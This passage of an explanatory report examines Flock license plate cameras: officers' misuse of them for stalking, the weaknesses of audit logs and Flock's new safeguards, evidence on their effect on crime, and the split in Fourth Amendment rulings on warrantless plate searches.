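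After Steffman admitted using Flock, Bakely asked for a restraining order. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a judge refused because Bakely couldn't prove that the abuse was continuing. The proof was in the search logs of the department Steffman ran. Bakely learned how often he had searched for her plate only when she entered it on Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects logs released by police. Police arrested Steffman in November 2025, and he died the following April, before trial.

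In Lufkin, Texas, an officer faces 100 felony counts for allegedly running more than 10,000 searches for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew. Five Indianapolis officers face charges of fraud and official misconduct, according to Tech Times UK's *Flock AI Scandal Explodes as Five More Cops Face Criminal Charges* (2026). An Indianapolis officer listed in the Institute for Justice's database allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times.

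Many of these cases are still allegations, but courts have convicted some officers. A California jury found a former deputy guilty of 10 charges, including stalking and unauthorized access to data, and he is serving a six-year sentence. Prosecutors said he had used Flock in a months-long campaign against his former fiancée.

The search in the best-known abortion case, by contrast, was apparently official police work. In 2025, a Texas sheriff's deputy searched 83,000 Flock cameras for a woman who had allegedly had a medication abortion. According to the Institute for Justice, her abusive partner had asked the deputy to do it. The search included cameras in Illinois, where the law restricts sharing plate data for such cases, so it was misuse by Illinois's standards, though not clearly by the sheriff's.

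Searches tied to protests raise a similar problem. Common Dreams lists spying on protesters among the abuses police have committed with Flock. But officers may have a good reason to look for a car after an assault at a protest. A log entry that contains only the word "protest" doesn't show whether the driver was a suspect or had merely attended.

### Why audit logs miss so much

An entry in Flock's audit log can include the officer's name, the plate, the reason for the search, the number of cameras searched and the period covered, according to Have I Been Flocked's *How to Request Audit Logs*. Some departments publish a heavily redacted version of the log.

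These logs are good evidence once someone suspects an officer, but they are not a reliable way to detect misuse. Internal investigations first uncovered only a few of the dozens of stalking cases in the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. Most came to light after victims complained. Journalists found others. In Pinellas County, Florida, reporters noticed odd patterns in the audit data, and police then arrested a deputy accused of searching 300 times for a woman he wanted to date.

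Langley sees the same cases as proof that the logs work, telling the Post that "Flock actually found cops that abused their power." That is fair for some recent cases, but in many earlier ones, no one checked the logs until a victim worked out what was happening.

One reason is that officers can type almost anything as the purpose of a search. The Institute for Justice found that officers in Norfolk, Virginia, entered "cj," "stolen" or "inv" for almost one in three of the 230,000 searches they ran in two years. No one caught an officer who kept entering "la la la la." Officers can also give a false reason that sounds legitimate. In Menasha, Wisconsin, an officer allegedly checked whether his girlfriend had gone to an abortion clinic and labeled his searches "welfare" checks. He has pleaded not guilty.

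The LAPD's practice shows how a department can keep detailed logs and still miss an officer who is stalking someone. Suppose an officer looks up his ex-wife's plate twice a week in the Motorola application, which the LAPD still uses. He enters a real burglary case number and chooses "crime analysis" from the menu of reasons. The department keeps a record for five years of his username, the time, the plate and the stated purpose.

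The technology bureau's monthly review of search terms probably wouldn't catch the officer, because "crime analysis" is an ordinary entry. The bureau doesn't formally document these reviews, so if his ex-wife complains a year later, there may be no record of what the reviewers saw. To catch him without her help, the reviewers would have to count how often he searched for the same plate, or open the burglary file and find that her car isn't in it.

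LAPD policy also requires periodic audits, but the Audit Division's 2022 report is still the only one. It found inactive accounts that the department had failed to close, and an administrator now checks for them every weekday, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General. In Akron, Ohio, by comparison, an officer could keep searching Flock while on leave after a fatal shooting, and again while suspended.

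The inspector general's key findings include no allegation that an LAPD officer stalked anyone, but the department's checks weren't designed to detect stalking. The yearly audits he recommended could detect it if they compare searches with case files. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, recommends such comparisons and audits at random times in Security Management's *Clocking Flock*. He argues that knowing someone will read the logs deters officers more than harsh penalties do.

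### Flock's first changes

In June 2025, Flock announced a filter to block prohibited searches. If an officer gives a reason related to immigration enforcement or reproductive care, the software leaves out the cameras of any department that has the filter on. Flock applies the filter automatically in states that clearly ban such searches, according to Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025). The filter could have kept the Texas deputy's search out of Illinois, provided he gave the real reason.

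Flock's software blocks searches for prohibited reasons, but an officer can enter a different reason. Police soon found that the software accepted "investigation" or even "hehehe," according to the ACLU of Maine. Flock says it doesn't log prohibited queries. If an officer's search is blocked and the officer tries again with different words, the log won't include the first attempt, which might have been the best evidence of what the officer was doing.

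After admitting to its federal pilot programs in August 2025, Flock offered customers more training on sharing settings and user roles, according to Flock Safety's *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025). Training could help chiefs who didn't know what their departments were sharing, but it wouldn't stop a chief who knew and had no objection.

In December 2025, Flock began requiring officers to choose an offense type from a menu, the company told California agencies. This made entries easier to sort and compare, but it doesn't verify that they are true, and a dishonest officer can pick an acceptable answer from the list.

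That month Flock also made the logs less useful to outsiders. It removed plates, vehicle descriptions and officers' names from the log that shows a department who else has searched its cameras, according to Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*. In January 2026, Flock told customers it would also remove the reasons officers type for their searches, according to Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*. Flock said it wanted to protect officers and active investigations.

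Flock had a real problem to fix. A handful of police departments had released search logs without blacking out the plates, exposing millions of people whom police had searched for, according to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*. But some victims learned from those releases that an officer was following them. In Milwaukee, two people found their plates on Have I Been Flocked, and an officer accused of nearly 180 searches later resigned. A department can still examine its own officers' searches, but it now has less information for questioning searches by other departments' officers.

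### The August 2026 changes

Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, announced the following changes about a week after the Post's investigation.

| Change | Problem it addresses | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Case code for every police search | Vague or missing reasons | Officers can enter the code of an unrelated case |
| Audit Assistance, which flags unusual searches | No routine review | Occasional searches may look normal |
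| Automatic lockout after abnormal activity | Officers who keep searching before anyone reviews them | The software has to detect them first |
| Limits on the offenses outside agencies can search for | Searches that break local rules | Officers can choose a false offense |
| Seven-day default retention | Long location histories | Existing customers keep their old periods |
| Multi-factor login | Stolen or borrowed passwords | Misuse by the account's real owner |

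Flock has offered case codes as an option since July 2025 and Audit Assistance since April 2026. It plans to make both mandatory for police by the end of the year. Officers will be able to skip the case code in an emergency, but the software will flag the search for review.

Rankin and Lauer (2026) write in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* that the code has to come from the department's own records system. That should prevent entries such as "la la la la." But Flock's announcement doesn't describe any check that the plate belongs to the case, so the LAPD officer in the example above could still enter the code for his burglary case.

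Audit Assistance is more promising because it checks what officers do, not only what they type. It checks for repeated searches of one plate and bursts of searches in the middle of the night, which would fit Steffman's searches well. The police department in Savannah, Georgia, said the tool had alerted it to misuse. The department fired six employees, four of them officers, over accusations that included searching for friends and family.

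Nobody outside Flock has shown how often the tool misses misuse, and the ACLU points out that no one has independently evaluated it. Flock won't disclose the tool's criteria, arguing that officers could use them to avoid detection. The software looks for activity outside a department's typical usage, according to Augusta CEO's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance* (2026). If many officers in a department look up people they know, those searches might not stand out. A small number of searches might not stand out either, such as the five that The Marshall Project (2026) reported in the Menasha officer's case.

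The warning also helps only if someone acts on it. Flock sends it to the department's own administrator, who in some towns is the police chief. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, both the chief and his deputy resigned after allegedly using Flock to track the chief's ex-wife. An alert sent to either of them would have done little to protect her. Langley hopes that mayors and city managers will press for regular audits, but Flock hasn't said it will require a reviewer from outside the department.

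The lockout would at least interrupt an officer before anyone read the alert. Langley promised it in his post, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reported the same day that Flock was still considering it, so it may arrive later than the other changes.

The new seven-day retention period applies by default only to new police customers, according to Flock Safety's *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers* (2026), so the change is narrower than some headlines suggested. Departments can also keep particular records longer as evidence in a case. Langley defended seven days by noting that officers run more than 90 percent of searches without a full plate within a week. That figure excludes full-plate searches, the kind an officer uses to follow someone he knows.

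Shorter retention would limit what an officer could learn from a single search. It wouldn't have done much to stop Steffman, who searched over about 13 months, sometimes dozens of times a week. Anyone who searches that often can build a long history even if the system keeps data for only seven days.

Langley said he hadn't made the safeguards mandatory earlier because he expected state and local lawmakers to do it. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project welcomed the case codes but saw "no reason" why Flock hadn't designed the system that way from the start. His criticism is hard to answer because Flock already had the tools and made them mandatory only after the Post's report. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice called the changes "window dressing" because officers can still search without a judge's approval. That understates the value of Audit Assistance, which has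 already exposed some officers, but he is right that most of the changes help departments find misuse after a search instead of preventing it.

### Security of the cameras and accounts

Someone without a police login could also get the data by breaking into a camera or an account. In November 2025, an independent researcher compiled reported weaknesses in Flock's cameras, gunshot detectors and apps in a paper. SimeonOnSecurity counts 51 findings in it. A reported weakness doesn't prove that anyone has used it to steal data, and the severity of each one matters more than the total.

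Flock responded that it was committed to improving its security and pointed to its work with the federal cybersecurity agency (Flock Safety, 2025). It described weaknesses disclosed earlier that year as low severity. In the Flock Safety security timeline, the company called online claims that it had been hacked "false and/or misleading."

Since the start of August 2026, Flock has required multi-factor authentication, which means users must provide a second proof of identity besides their password. This makes a stolen password much less useful. An officer would also find it harder to borrow a colleague's login, as the Indianapolis officer allegedly did, unless the colleague helped. Flock has also set up a program that lets researchers report weaknesses and get credit for them.

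Flock Safety hired a security firm, Bishop Fox, to test its products. Flock says the firm has no incentive to produce favorable results, but Flock is paying for the work, so outsiders will want to see the findings. Langley promised to publish a summary in September 2026, along with what Flock had done to fix the problems, but it doesn't appear to have come out by early December.

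## Do the cameras help solve crimes?

Plate readers help police find stolen cars and identify suspects in individual cases. It is less certain that they raise the overall share of crimes police solve, or that they reduce crime. In the largest study so far, vehicle thefts fell about 11 percent after police departments installed Flock cameras, but thefts had started falling before the cameras were turned on.

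### What each claim would need

Supporters often claim that the cameras recover stolen cars, help police solve cases and lower crime. Each claim needs different evidence.

To show that cameras increase recoveries of stolen cars, researchers have to compare how many are found, or how quickly, with and without the cameras. A police report can show that an alert led officers to a particular car, but that car might have been found anyway, because most stolen cars turn up eventually.

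The clearance rate, the usual measure of how well police solve crimes, is the share of reported crimes they solve, typically by arresting someone. Many departments instead count the cases in which detectives used the cameras. That count includes cases detectives would have solved anyway, with a witness or a store's security video.

The claim that cameras reduce crime is the hardest to prove because researchers have to estimate how much crime there would have been without them, usually by tracking similar places that didn't install them. This comparison matters a lot for car theft, which surged nationally after 2019 and has since fallen, so almost any city that installed cameras near the peak can report a decline.

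### The older research

The strongest experiments are more than a decade old and tested license plate readers on patrol cars. *License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots* (Lum, Hibdon and colleagues, 2011) describes a randomized trial in two neighboring jurisdictions. The researchers, mostly from George Mason University, sent patrols with readers to places with a lot of auto theft and detected no effect on thefts.

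*Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona*, by Bruce Taylor, Christopher Koper and Daniel Woods, compared a specialized auto theft unit's patrols with and without license plate readers. It found that officers with readers scanned more plates, got more matches, made more arrests and recovered more cars, but thefts didn't fall.

The same three researchers published another analysis in 2013, on short patrols in Mesa, Arizona. A four-officer squad used plate readers on some routes and checked plates by hand on others. According to the Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*, car thefts fell on the hand-checked routes in the weeks after the patrols, but not on the routes with readers. Officers checking by hand may have been more visible to thieves.

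These trials provide little evidence about networks of fixed cameras that record around the clock. They are more relevant to the readers the LAPD kept, because most of those are in patrol cars.

The first good evidence on fixed cameras came from Charlotte, North Carolina. *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (Koper and Lum, 2019) examined auto theft, vehicle parts theft and robbery cases after the city installed nearly 100 readers. Police solved more auto thefts and robberies in the areas with the most cameras, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between the cases, the improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance. Charlotte also had a real-time crime center and many ordinary surveillance cameras, so the researchers couldn't have isolated the readers' effect anyway.

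An evaluation published in 2025 found fewer shootings, car thefts and property crimes in Atlantic City, New Jersey, after the city expanded its camera network, according to the Reason Foundation. But the city started another crime-fighting program in the same month, which may also explain the declines. Police also solved more shootings, but the increase was too small to rule out chance.

Lum, Koper and colleagues (2025) concluded in a review in *Measuring the Cost-Effectiveness of New Technologies in Policing* that the effect of any police technology depends heavily on how a department uses it. This may explain the mixed results, since an alert does little good if no officer is free to respond.

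### The 2026 study of 216 agencies

In the summer of 2026, the criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams released a working paper on fixed Flock cameras across the country. Flock gave them the dates when 216 law enforcement agencies turned on their first cameras, between 2017 and 2023. Mourtgos and Adams compared those agencies' monthly FBI crime figures with those of agencies that had no Flock cameras at the time. The typical agency had six cameras in the first month and 23 after a year.

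*ALPRs and Vehicle Theft* (West, 2026) gives the size of the comparison group as 3,108 agencies. Mourtgos and Adams wrote in City Journal that they used about 1,800 agencies of similar size, which may be a subset of the 3,108.

The table shows the main results, along with what was happening before the cameras went live.

| Measure | Change in the year after installation | Trend just before installation |
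|---|---|---|
| Vehicle thefts | Down 11% | Already falling for four months |
| Vehicle thefts relative to other property crime | Down 5.2% | Similar to agencies without cameras |
| Arrest rate for vehicle theft | Up 15.9% | Already rising for three months |

The last column is the main problem with the study. Suppose a police department sets up an auto theft squad in January and turns on its cameras in April. The squad starts making arrests, and thefts begin to fall. By summer, the department looks much better than a similar one without cameras, but some or all of the improvement is due to the squad.

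Mourtgos and Adams acknowledge this problem for arrests. They suggest that departments may have been preparing for the cameras, testing a few early or running a wider campaign against car theft. Some installation dates could also be wrong. In City Journal, they argue that the fall in thefts is more convincing because it lasted all year and other property crime didn't fall as much. But they don't mention there that thefts had also started falling early, and a good auto theft squad could produce the same pattern.

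West works for the Institute for Justice, which is suing two cities over plate readers, so he has a reason to be critical. His objection is still strong because it is based on the paper's own tables.

The 5.2 percent figure is the more credible of the two theft estimates because the two groups of agencies had been on similar paths before the cameras arrived. It also suggests that part of the 11 percent reflects a broader fall in property crime. If thefts fell 11 percent but only 5.2 percent relative to other property crime, the other crimes must have fallen by roughly 6 percent. (This is a rough calculation, since the two estimates come from separate models, and the researchers found no statistically significant fall in other property crime.)

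The increase in arrests is also small in absolute terms. Police nationwide cleared only 8.2 percent of vehicle thefts by arrest in 2023. A 15.9 percent increase would raise that rate to about 9.5 percent, or a little over one more arrest for every 100 thefts.

The study offers the least support for the claim that cameras recover more cars. Among cars that police or owners recovered, the typical recovery was just under seven hours (0.28 days) sooner. Across all stolen cars, the researchers found no improvement. They explain that a camera can help only if the car passes it, the plate is readable and already on a hot list, and an officer can respond. Owners find many cars themselves, and others turn up abandoned or crashed.

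Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) promotes the results for thefts and arrests and notes that arrests had been rising earlier. It leaves out the finding that recoveries didn't improve overall. Instead, it cites the company's own survey of nearly 700 agencies, in which more than 40 percent said Flock was involved in at least half of their stolen car recoveries. Both results could be true, because a camera can be involved in recovering a car that someone would have found anyway. Flock says it didn't fund the study or influence its findings.

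### Flock's claim to help solve 10 percent of crime

In early 2024, Flock announced that 10 percent of reported crime in the United States was solved using its technology. The figure came from a company white paper based on data from 246 Flock customers, according to Forbes' *Flock Installed AI Cameras In This Small City* (2024). IPVM, a publication that covers the security industry, noted that the two listed authors were Flock employees. They had consulted two academics, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University and Richard Helfers of the University of Texas at Tyler.

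To extrapolate from those customers to the whole country, Flock had to assume that they were typical. Sarah Brayne, a sociologist who studies police surveillance, told Forbes that they were "not a random sample." Departments that buy cameras may have more car theft, more money or a stronger interest in investigations. Those that keep good records of their successes may also use Flock the most.

Counting a crime as solved using Flock also doesn't show that Flock made a difference. A detective might search Flock for a robber's car and later identify the robber from a fingerprint, and the case file may mention both.

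Forbes asked six criminal justice academics about the study, and all found problems with it. Jeffrey Fagan, a law professor at Columbia, doubted that it "would survive peer review." In 404 Media's *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*, Nhan said he "would have done things much differently." He changed the direction of his later research on Flock because he found police departments' data too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistical analysis.

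The number is also hard to believe. Taken literally, it means Flock helped solve 10 of every 100 reported crimes of all kinds. Yet police using every method available made arrests in only about eight of every 100 vehicle thefts, the crime the cameras should help with most. This doesn't disprove the claim, because police solve other crimes more often, but a figure that high needs much better evidence than Flock provided.

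Flock has also chosen favorable dates for its local success stories. It advertised a 70 percent fall in crime in San Marino, a wealthy town in Los Angeles County, based on a few months in 2021. Forbes found that the town had 60 residential burglaries in 2019, the year before the cameras arrived, and 63 in 2023. San Marino's police chief said the 70 percent figure was inaccurate, though he found the cameras useful.

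Flock claimed that the crime rate in one Dayton, Ohio, neighborhood fell 43 percent between 2018 and 2020, but its cameras had arrived only in March 2020. Flock told Forbes that its case studies were meant to show how different communities used the technology, not to promise other cities the same results.

### Denver's recoveries and arrests

Denver police say plate readers have helped them recover more than 400 stolen cars and seize more than 60 guns, according to Colorado Politics (2026). The mayor has said police also used the cameras in 16 homicide investigations, Westword reported.

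These recoveries helped the cars' owners, but the total doesn't show how many of the 400 cars would have stayed missing without the cameras. About 80 percent of stolen vehicles in Colorado were eventually found in 2025. If the 400 cars were typical, around 320 would have turned up anyway, although perhaps later or in worse condition.

A police commander cited in a Denver Gazette opinion piece also credited a 12-month pilot of the cameras with the fall in auto thefts from over 12,000 in 2023 to 8,550 in 2024. During the pilot, police made 289 arrests and recovered 170 vehicles, only about one for every 50 thefts.

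The arrests are more impressive. If all of them were for car theft, police made about three arrests for every 100 cars stolen, which is a lot for a crime that police rarely solve. But thefts fell by about 3,450, so each arrest would have had to prevent 12 thefts to explain the whole decline. Some prolific thieves may steal that many cars, and the cameras may have deterred other thieves, but it is much more likely that other things also contributed to the decline.

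Car thefts in Denver and Aurora may have fallen for several reasons. Denver's thefts began falling in 2023, before the city's Flock cameras went up in May 2024. Colorado also made all vehicle theft a felony in 2023, regardless of the car's value, according to Boulder County. In neighboring Aurora, thefts fell nearly 70 percent from 2022 to 2025. The City of Aurora (2026) credited plate readers, but also drones, patrols in high-theft areas and a policy that let officers chase suspected stolen cars.

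The LAPD's count of 337 recoveries and 74 arrests in two months has the same limitation, because the inspector general had no comparison showing what officers would have achieved without the readers.

### The case police make for the cameras

The best police argument for the cameras is that they help with investigations, not that they lower crime rates. When a witness remembers a car, a plate reader can help police find a name to check. Denver's police chief, Ron Thomas, said the cameras had solved serious crimes in which there was otherwise "little to no evidence."

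On August 22, 2024, San Francisco's new Flock cameras alerted police to a vehicle linked to car break-ins. Officers sent a drone, which filmed a burglary in progress and followed the vehicle through the city, so they didn't need a car chase. They disabled the vehicle, arrested all three suspects and returned the stolen property, according to the City of San Francisco. The plate reader helped police decide where to send the drone, but it didn't prove who committed the burglary.

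A successful case in San Francisco doesn't prove that the cameras lowered crime there. GrowSF's *Car Break-Ins Fall 88% From 2017 Peak* (2026) traces the sharp fall in break-ins to September 2023, when police and prosecutors began targeting organized crews. The city didn't start installing the cameras until March 2024, according to KQED's *San Francisco's New License Plate Readers Are Leading to Arrests*. The cameras may have helped keep break-ins low, but they couldn't have started the decline.

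Police also value the time the cameras save. In Eugene, Oregon, police said they recovered stolen cars 30 percent faster with plate readers. Right Now Oregon (2025) reported that the average recovery took 15.3 hours, compared with nearly 50 hours in 2024. That drop is almost 70 percent, so the 30 percent probably refers to another comparison. If police compared the 15.3 hours with the rest of 2025, recoveries without the readers were already taking about 22 hours. The readers would then have saved six or seven hours, close to what Mourtgos and Adams found nationally.

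A police lieutenant in Lexington, Kentucky, told Forbes that he expected the cameras to help police solve cases faster, but didn't think they would have a demonstrable effect on crime rates. His department didn't track how long cases took, so it couldn't check whether the cameras sped them up.

The cameras can also clear people. San Marino's police chief said they had helped his officers rule out false leads. But this depends on officers treating a plate read as a lead, not proof. In 2025, a Colorado officer accused Chrisanna Elser of stealing a package because a Flock camera had photographed her truck nearby. The camera had read her plate correctly, but she hadn't stolen the package. She spent two weeks gathering evidence before the police dropped the case.

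### What happened when cities switched the cameras off

Denver shut down its Flock cameras at the end of March 2026, and the city's replacements from Axon weren't running yet. Police recorded 312 vehicle thefts that April, down from 439 a year earlier. Auto Buzz Today's *Denver Shuts Down Flock Cameras, Auto Theft Declines* (2026) presented the 29 percent drop as a sign that the cameras hadn't made much difference, and a city councilmember who had opposed the cameras agreed.

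But thefts across Colorado fell 39 percent over the same period. If Denver had matched the state, it would have had about 268 thefts, 44 fewer than it did. Losing the cameras may have contributed to that gap, but the figures are weak evidence for either side because they cover only a single month and Denver's thefts may already have been falling more slowly than the rest of the state's.

The strongest evidence that switching off cameras does harm comes from Richmond, California. Police Chief Tim Simmons turned off the city's plate readers on November 19, 2025, after learning that outside agencies could search their data. He told the city council that by March, vehicle thefts had risen about 33 percent and arrests for them had fallen almost 60 percent (Contra Costa News, 2026). Car theft had been falling nationally, so a wider trend is less likely to explain Richmond's increase.

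The fall in arrests is especially easy to explain, because officers had stopped getting alerts about stolen cars passing the cameras. But the numbers may be small. Over the 31 months the system ran, police credited it with 274 arrests and 259 recovered vehicles, or about nine arrests and eight vehicles a month. A few prolific thieves could change the city's figures over one winter. Simmons said nothing else had changed, but he didn't compare Richmond with nearby cities, and he was asking the council to turn the cameras back on.

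He also gave the council a list of 51 serious crimes in which the cameras might have helped. Police were still investigating one of them, the carjacking and shooting of an elderly resident four days after the shutdown. Without the cameras, he said, officers had to knock on doors and ask businesses for video that often didn't show a plate.

Discussing the case of a missing girl, Simmons said that with the cameras on, police "would know exactly where that car is right now," Richmondside (2026) reported. That was an overstatement, because a plate reader can show only where a car last passed a camera, though even that could have helped the search. The council voted 4–3 to turn the cameras back on through December 2026.

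El Cerrito, next to Richmond, removed its last Flock cameras in August 2026. Two days later, someone shot and killed a man near an intersection where two of the cameras had been. Stoll's *What Happened When Flock Cameras Went Dark* recounts that a resident's security camera recorded the suspect's car but not a readable plate. Investigators identified the car with a neighboring agency's cameras, but the shooter remained at large.

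The case is good evidence that plate readers can provide a lead when other video fails. It also shows that before-and-after figures from a single city may understate how much the cameras help, because a city that removes its own can still benefit from cameras in neighboring cities, as long as those cities keep them.

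## What does the law allow?

Police in the United States can photograph license plates on public roads and compare them with a hot list without a warrant. Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to look up where a car has been over days or weeks. In October 2026, a federal judge in Oklahoma ruled that such a search without a warrant was unconstitutional, and in November a federal judge in Alabama rejected her reasoning. California has separate rules about who can receive the data, and those rules are behind much of the dispute in Los Angeles.

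### When photographs become tracking

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. In general, police conduct a search when they intrude on privacy that people can reasonably expect. To do so, they usually need a warrant, which a judge issues only if there is good reason to expect that the search will find evidence of a crime (probable cause). If what police do isn't a search, the amendment doesn't require them to have a reason for it.

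Photographing a license plate once is clearly legal, because drivers must display their plates and anyone on the street can read them. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police used a radio beeper to follow a drum of chemicals to a cabin. The Supreme Court ruled that people driving on public roads can't reasonably expect privacy in their movements from one place to another.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), however, the court ruled 5–4 that police need a warrant for long-term phone location records, The Record recounts. Investigators had obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's records from his phone companies, with an average of 101 location points a day. A phone goes almost everywhere its owner goes, so its location history can reveal family, religious and political ties. It also lets police look back at the movements of someone they had no reason to suspect at the time. The majority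 held that seven days of records were enough to count as a search, but added that it wasn't questioning ordinary tools such as security cameras, so both sides in the plate reader cases rely on the ruling.

Suppose a woman regularly drives past one camera near her home, another near a cancer clinic and a third near a mosque. Each photograph shows only a car on a road, but an officer who searched for her plate over a month would see the photographs in order and could probably guess that she has cancer and where she worships. The ACLU makes this argument in *Schmidt v. Norfolk* about combining many location points into one database. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Amicus Brief Arguing City’s Use of Flock ALPRs Violated Fourth Amendment* (2026) adds that police can identify people by combining the plate reads with other data.

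Flock Safety responds in *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025) that its cameras take still images at fixed places and don't keep an "always-on dossier" of anyone's movements. A phone reports its location even when its owner is at home or in a doctor's office, but a plate reader can't show who was driving, where the car stopped or what happened between two cameras.

Flock accurately describes how the system collects data, and its critics accurately describe what an officer can later learn from that data. Flock's reply is convincing for a town with six cameras, but it gets weaker as a network grows, and Flock sells access to a very large one.

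### The Norfolk lawsuit

The main test case comes from Norfolk, Virginia, which has 176 Flock cameras. Two local residents, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, represented by the Institute for Justice, sued the city and its police chief in 2024. They challenged the whole program, not a particular search. According to their court filings, Norfolk's cameras recorded Schmidt's car 526 times between mid-February and early July 2025, about four times a day.

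Judge Mark Davis refused to dismiss the case in February 2025, when he had to assume that the residents' factual claims were true. After seeing the evidence, he ruled for the city in January 2026 without a trial. *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, lists two outside briefs and a statement from the federal government, all supporting the city.

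Davis compared the cameras with the phone records in *Carpenter* and with a Baltimore program that filmed the city from planes. The Fourth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, had ruled against the Baltimore program in 2021. Davis found Norfolk's cameras far less comprehensive than either. They record cars only at fixed points on public roads, so he concluded that they don't reveal the "whole" of a person's movements.

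The residents appealed to the Fourth Circuit, and their lawyers filed the *Opening Brief of Appellants* on April 13 (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026). The appeal was still pending in October.

The residents have a better chance on appeal than the January ruling suggests. The Baltimore planes didn't fly at night, and their images showed people only as dots, but the Fourth Circuit found that police could fill in the gaps with other information. The court could apply the same reasoning to the gaps between Norfolk's cameras. It will also have to consider *Chatrie v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2026, after Davis ruled.

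*Chatrie* concerned a geofence search, in which police ask a technology company which phones were near a crime scene. A majority of the justices found that the Fourth Amendment limits police searches of past phone locations held by such companies (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence decision*). The phone data in that case covered no more than about two hours, which makes it harder to argue that only weeks of tracking can count as a search. But the city can still argue that its cameras are different, because phones go inside homes and plate readers can't see into them.

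### Why judges in Oklahoma and Alabama disagreed

In May 2026, Freddie Alaniz, a sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, saw Melisa Kyle change lanes without signaling. Her car had a California plate, so he searched for it in Flock's national database before pulling her over. He found about 50 sightings of the car in several states over a month. During the stop, he questioned her about her travels, then searched the car and found a large amount of methamphetamine.

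On October 1, Judge Sara Hill ruled that the Flock search was unconstitutional and that prosecutors couldn't use the drugs as evidence. She acknowledged that plate readers give less detail than phone records, but she was troubled that police could record everyone's whereabouts over an extended period and then use the information "for any purpose whenever convenient," as Smalley quotes her. She also answered the argument from *Knotts* by pointing out that phones move through public places too.

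The next month, a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex asked Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama to exclude Flock evidence for the same reason. Lewis refused, writing that the database gives only "a snapshot of the suspect’s location at a discrete time" (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). He also criticized Hill for considering how the network might grow, saying that a court must rule on the facts as they are.

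That criticism is fair when applied to Hill's comparison of a future network to a fleet of drones hovering over a city. But her ruling didn't depend on a prediction, because Alaniz had already received a month of sightings. The word "snapshot," though accurate for a single read, is a poor description of 50.

| Case | What police had or could search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter*, 2018 | 127 days of phone records, about 101 points a day | Warrant needed |
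| Baltimore planes, 2021 | Film of most of the city during the day | Probably unconstitutional |
| Norfolk, January 2026 | 176 cameras, about four reads a day of one resident's car | No search |
| Oklahoma, October 2026 | About 50 reads of one car in a month | Unconstitutional search |
| Alabama, November 2026 | A database search for one suspect's plate | No violation |

The amount of data can't explain why Kyle won and Schmidt lost. Kyle's car appeared less than twice a day on average, less than half as often as Schmidt's. One reason may be that Hill was judging an actual search, by a deputy with little reason to suspect Kyle, while Davis was judging a system as a whole. Another may be that *Chatrie* was decided between the two rulings.

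The disagreement predates *Chatrie*. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, a robbery case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called the constitutionality of warrantless plate searches a "close and difficult" question. More cases are coming, including a Texas appeal by a man connected to five armed robberies (Jones, 2026, *Convicted NTX burglar argues Flock camera use violated constitutional rights*).

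Two weeks before Lewis ruled, law professor Matthew Tokson argued in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026) that the recent cases point against the cameras. Flock said that Hill's ruling goes against "the overwhelming weight of authority", including other recent decisions in Oklahoma. Flock is right that most rulings so far have gone the other way, but many of them came before *Chatrie*, so the count isn't a good guide to what appeals courts will do. None of these trial court rulings binds judges elsewhere.

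### Why a middle position is hard to find

A natural compromise would be to let police use a few cameras without a warrant but require one once the network gets too big. The highest court in Massachusetts suggested this in 2020, when it ruled that police use of four cameras on the bridges to Cape Cod was not a search, but that using enough cameras in enough places would be.

Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor, thinks such a rule would fail. In a lecture summarized in Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* (2026), he argues that police would stay just below any limit on the number of cameras. He also thinks it would be hard to apply a rule that treated combining data from different cameras as a search. In his view, courts can coherently hold only that using plate readers on public roads is always a search or that it never is.

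Network lookup makes the first problem worse than Kerr's example of a town near the limit. A town with five cameras of its own may be able to search thousands of others, so a judge would have to decide which cameras count. But courts could limit the period an officer searches instead of the number of cameras. *Carpenter* came close to doing that when it held that seven days of phone records were enough. A limit of, say, 48 hours would be arbitrary, but police could follow it, and it would be easy to check in an audit log. (Flock's new default retention period happens to be seven days, so the default alone wouldn't take a full search below the *Carpenter* mark.)

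If other courts follow Hill, officers would need warrants for some historical searches. Experts told Smalley that this would make the technology significantly less valuable to police. The effect on hot list alerts would probably be small, since an alert about a stolen car doesn't reveal a month of the driver's movements. Police can also usually act without a warrant in an emergency, such as a kidnapping. Detectives who know which car a gunman used should often be able to get a warrant, but a deputy curious about an out-of-state plate or an officer looking for his ex-wife would not be able to get one.

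How courts would rule on a search by place and time is harder to predict. A request for every plate read near a shooting is similar to the geofence search in *Chatrie*, although it identifies cars on a public road rather than phones.

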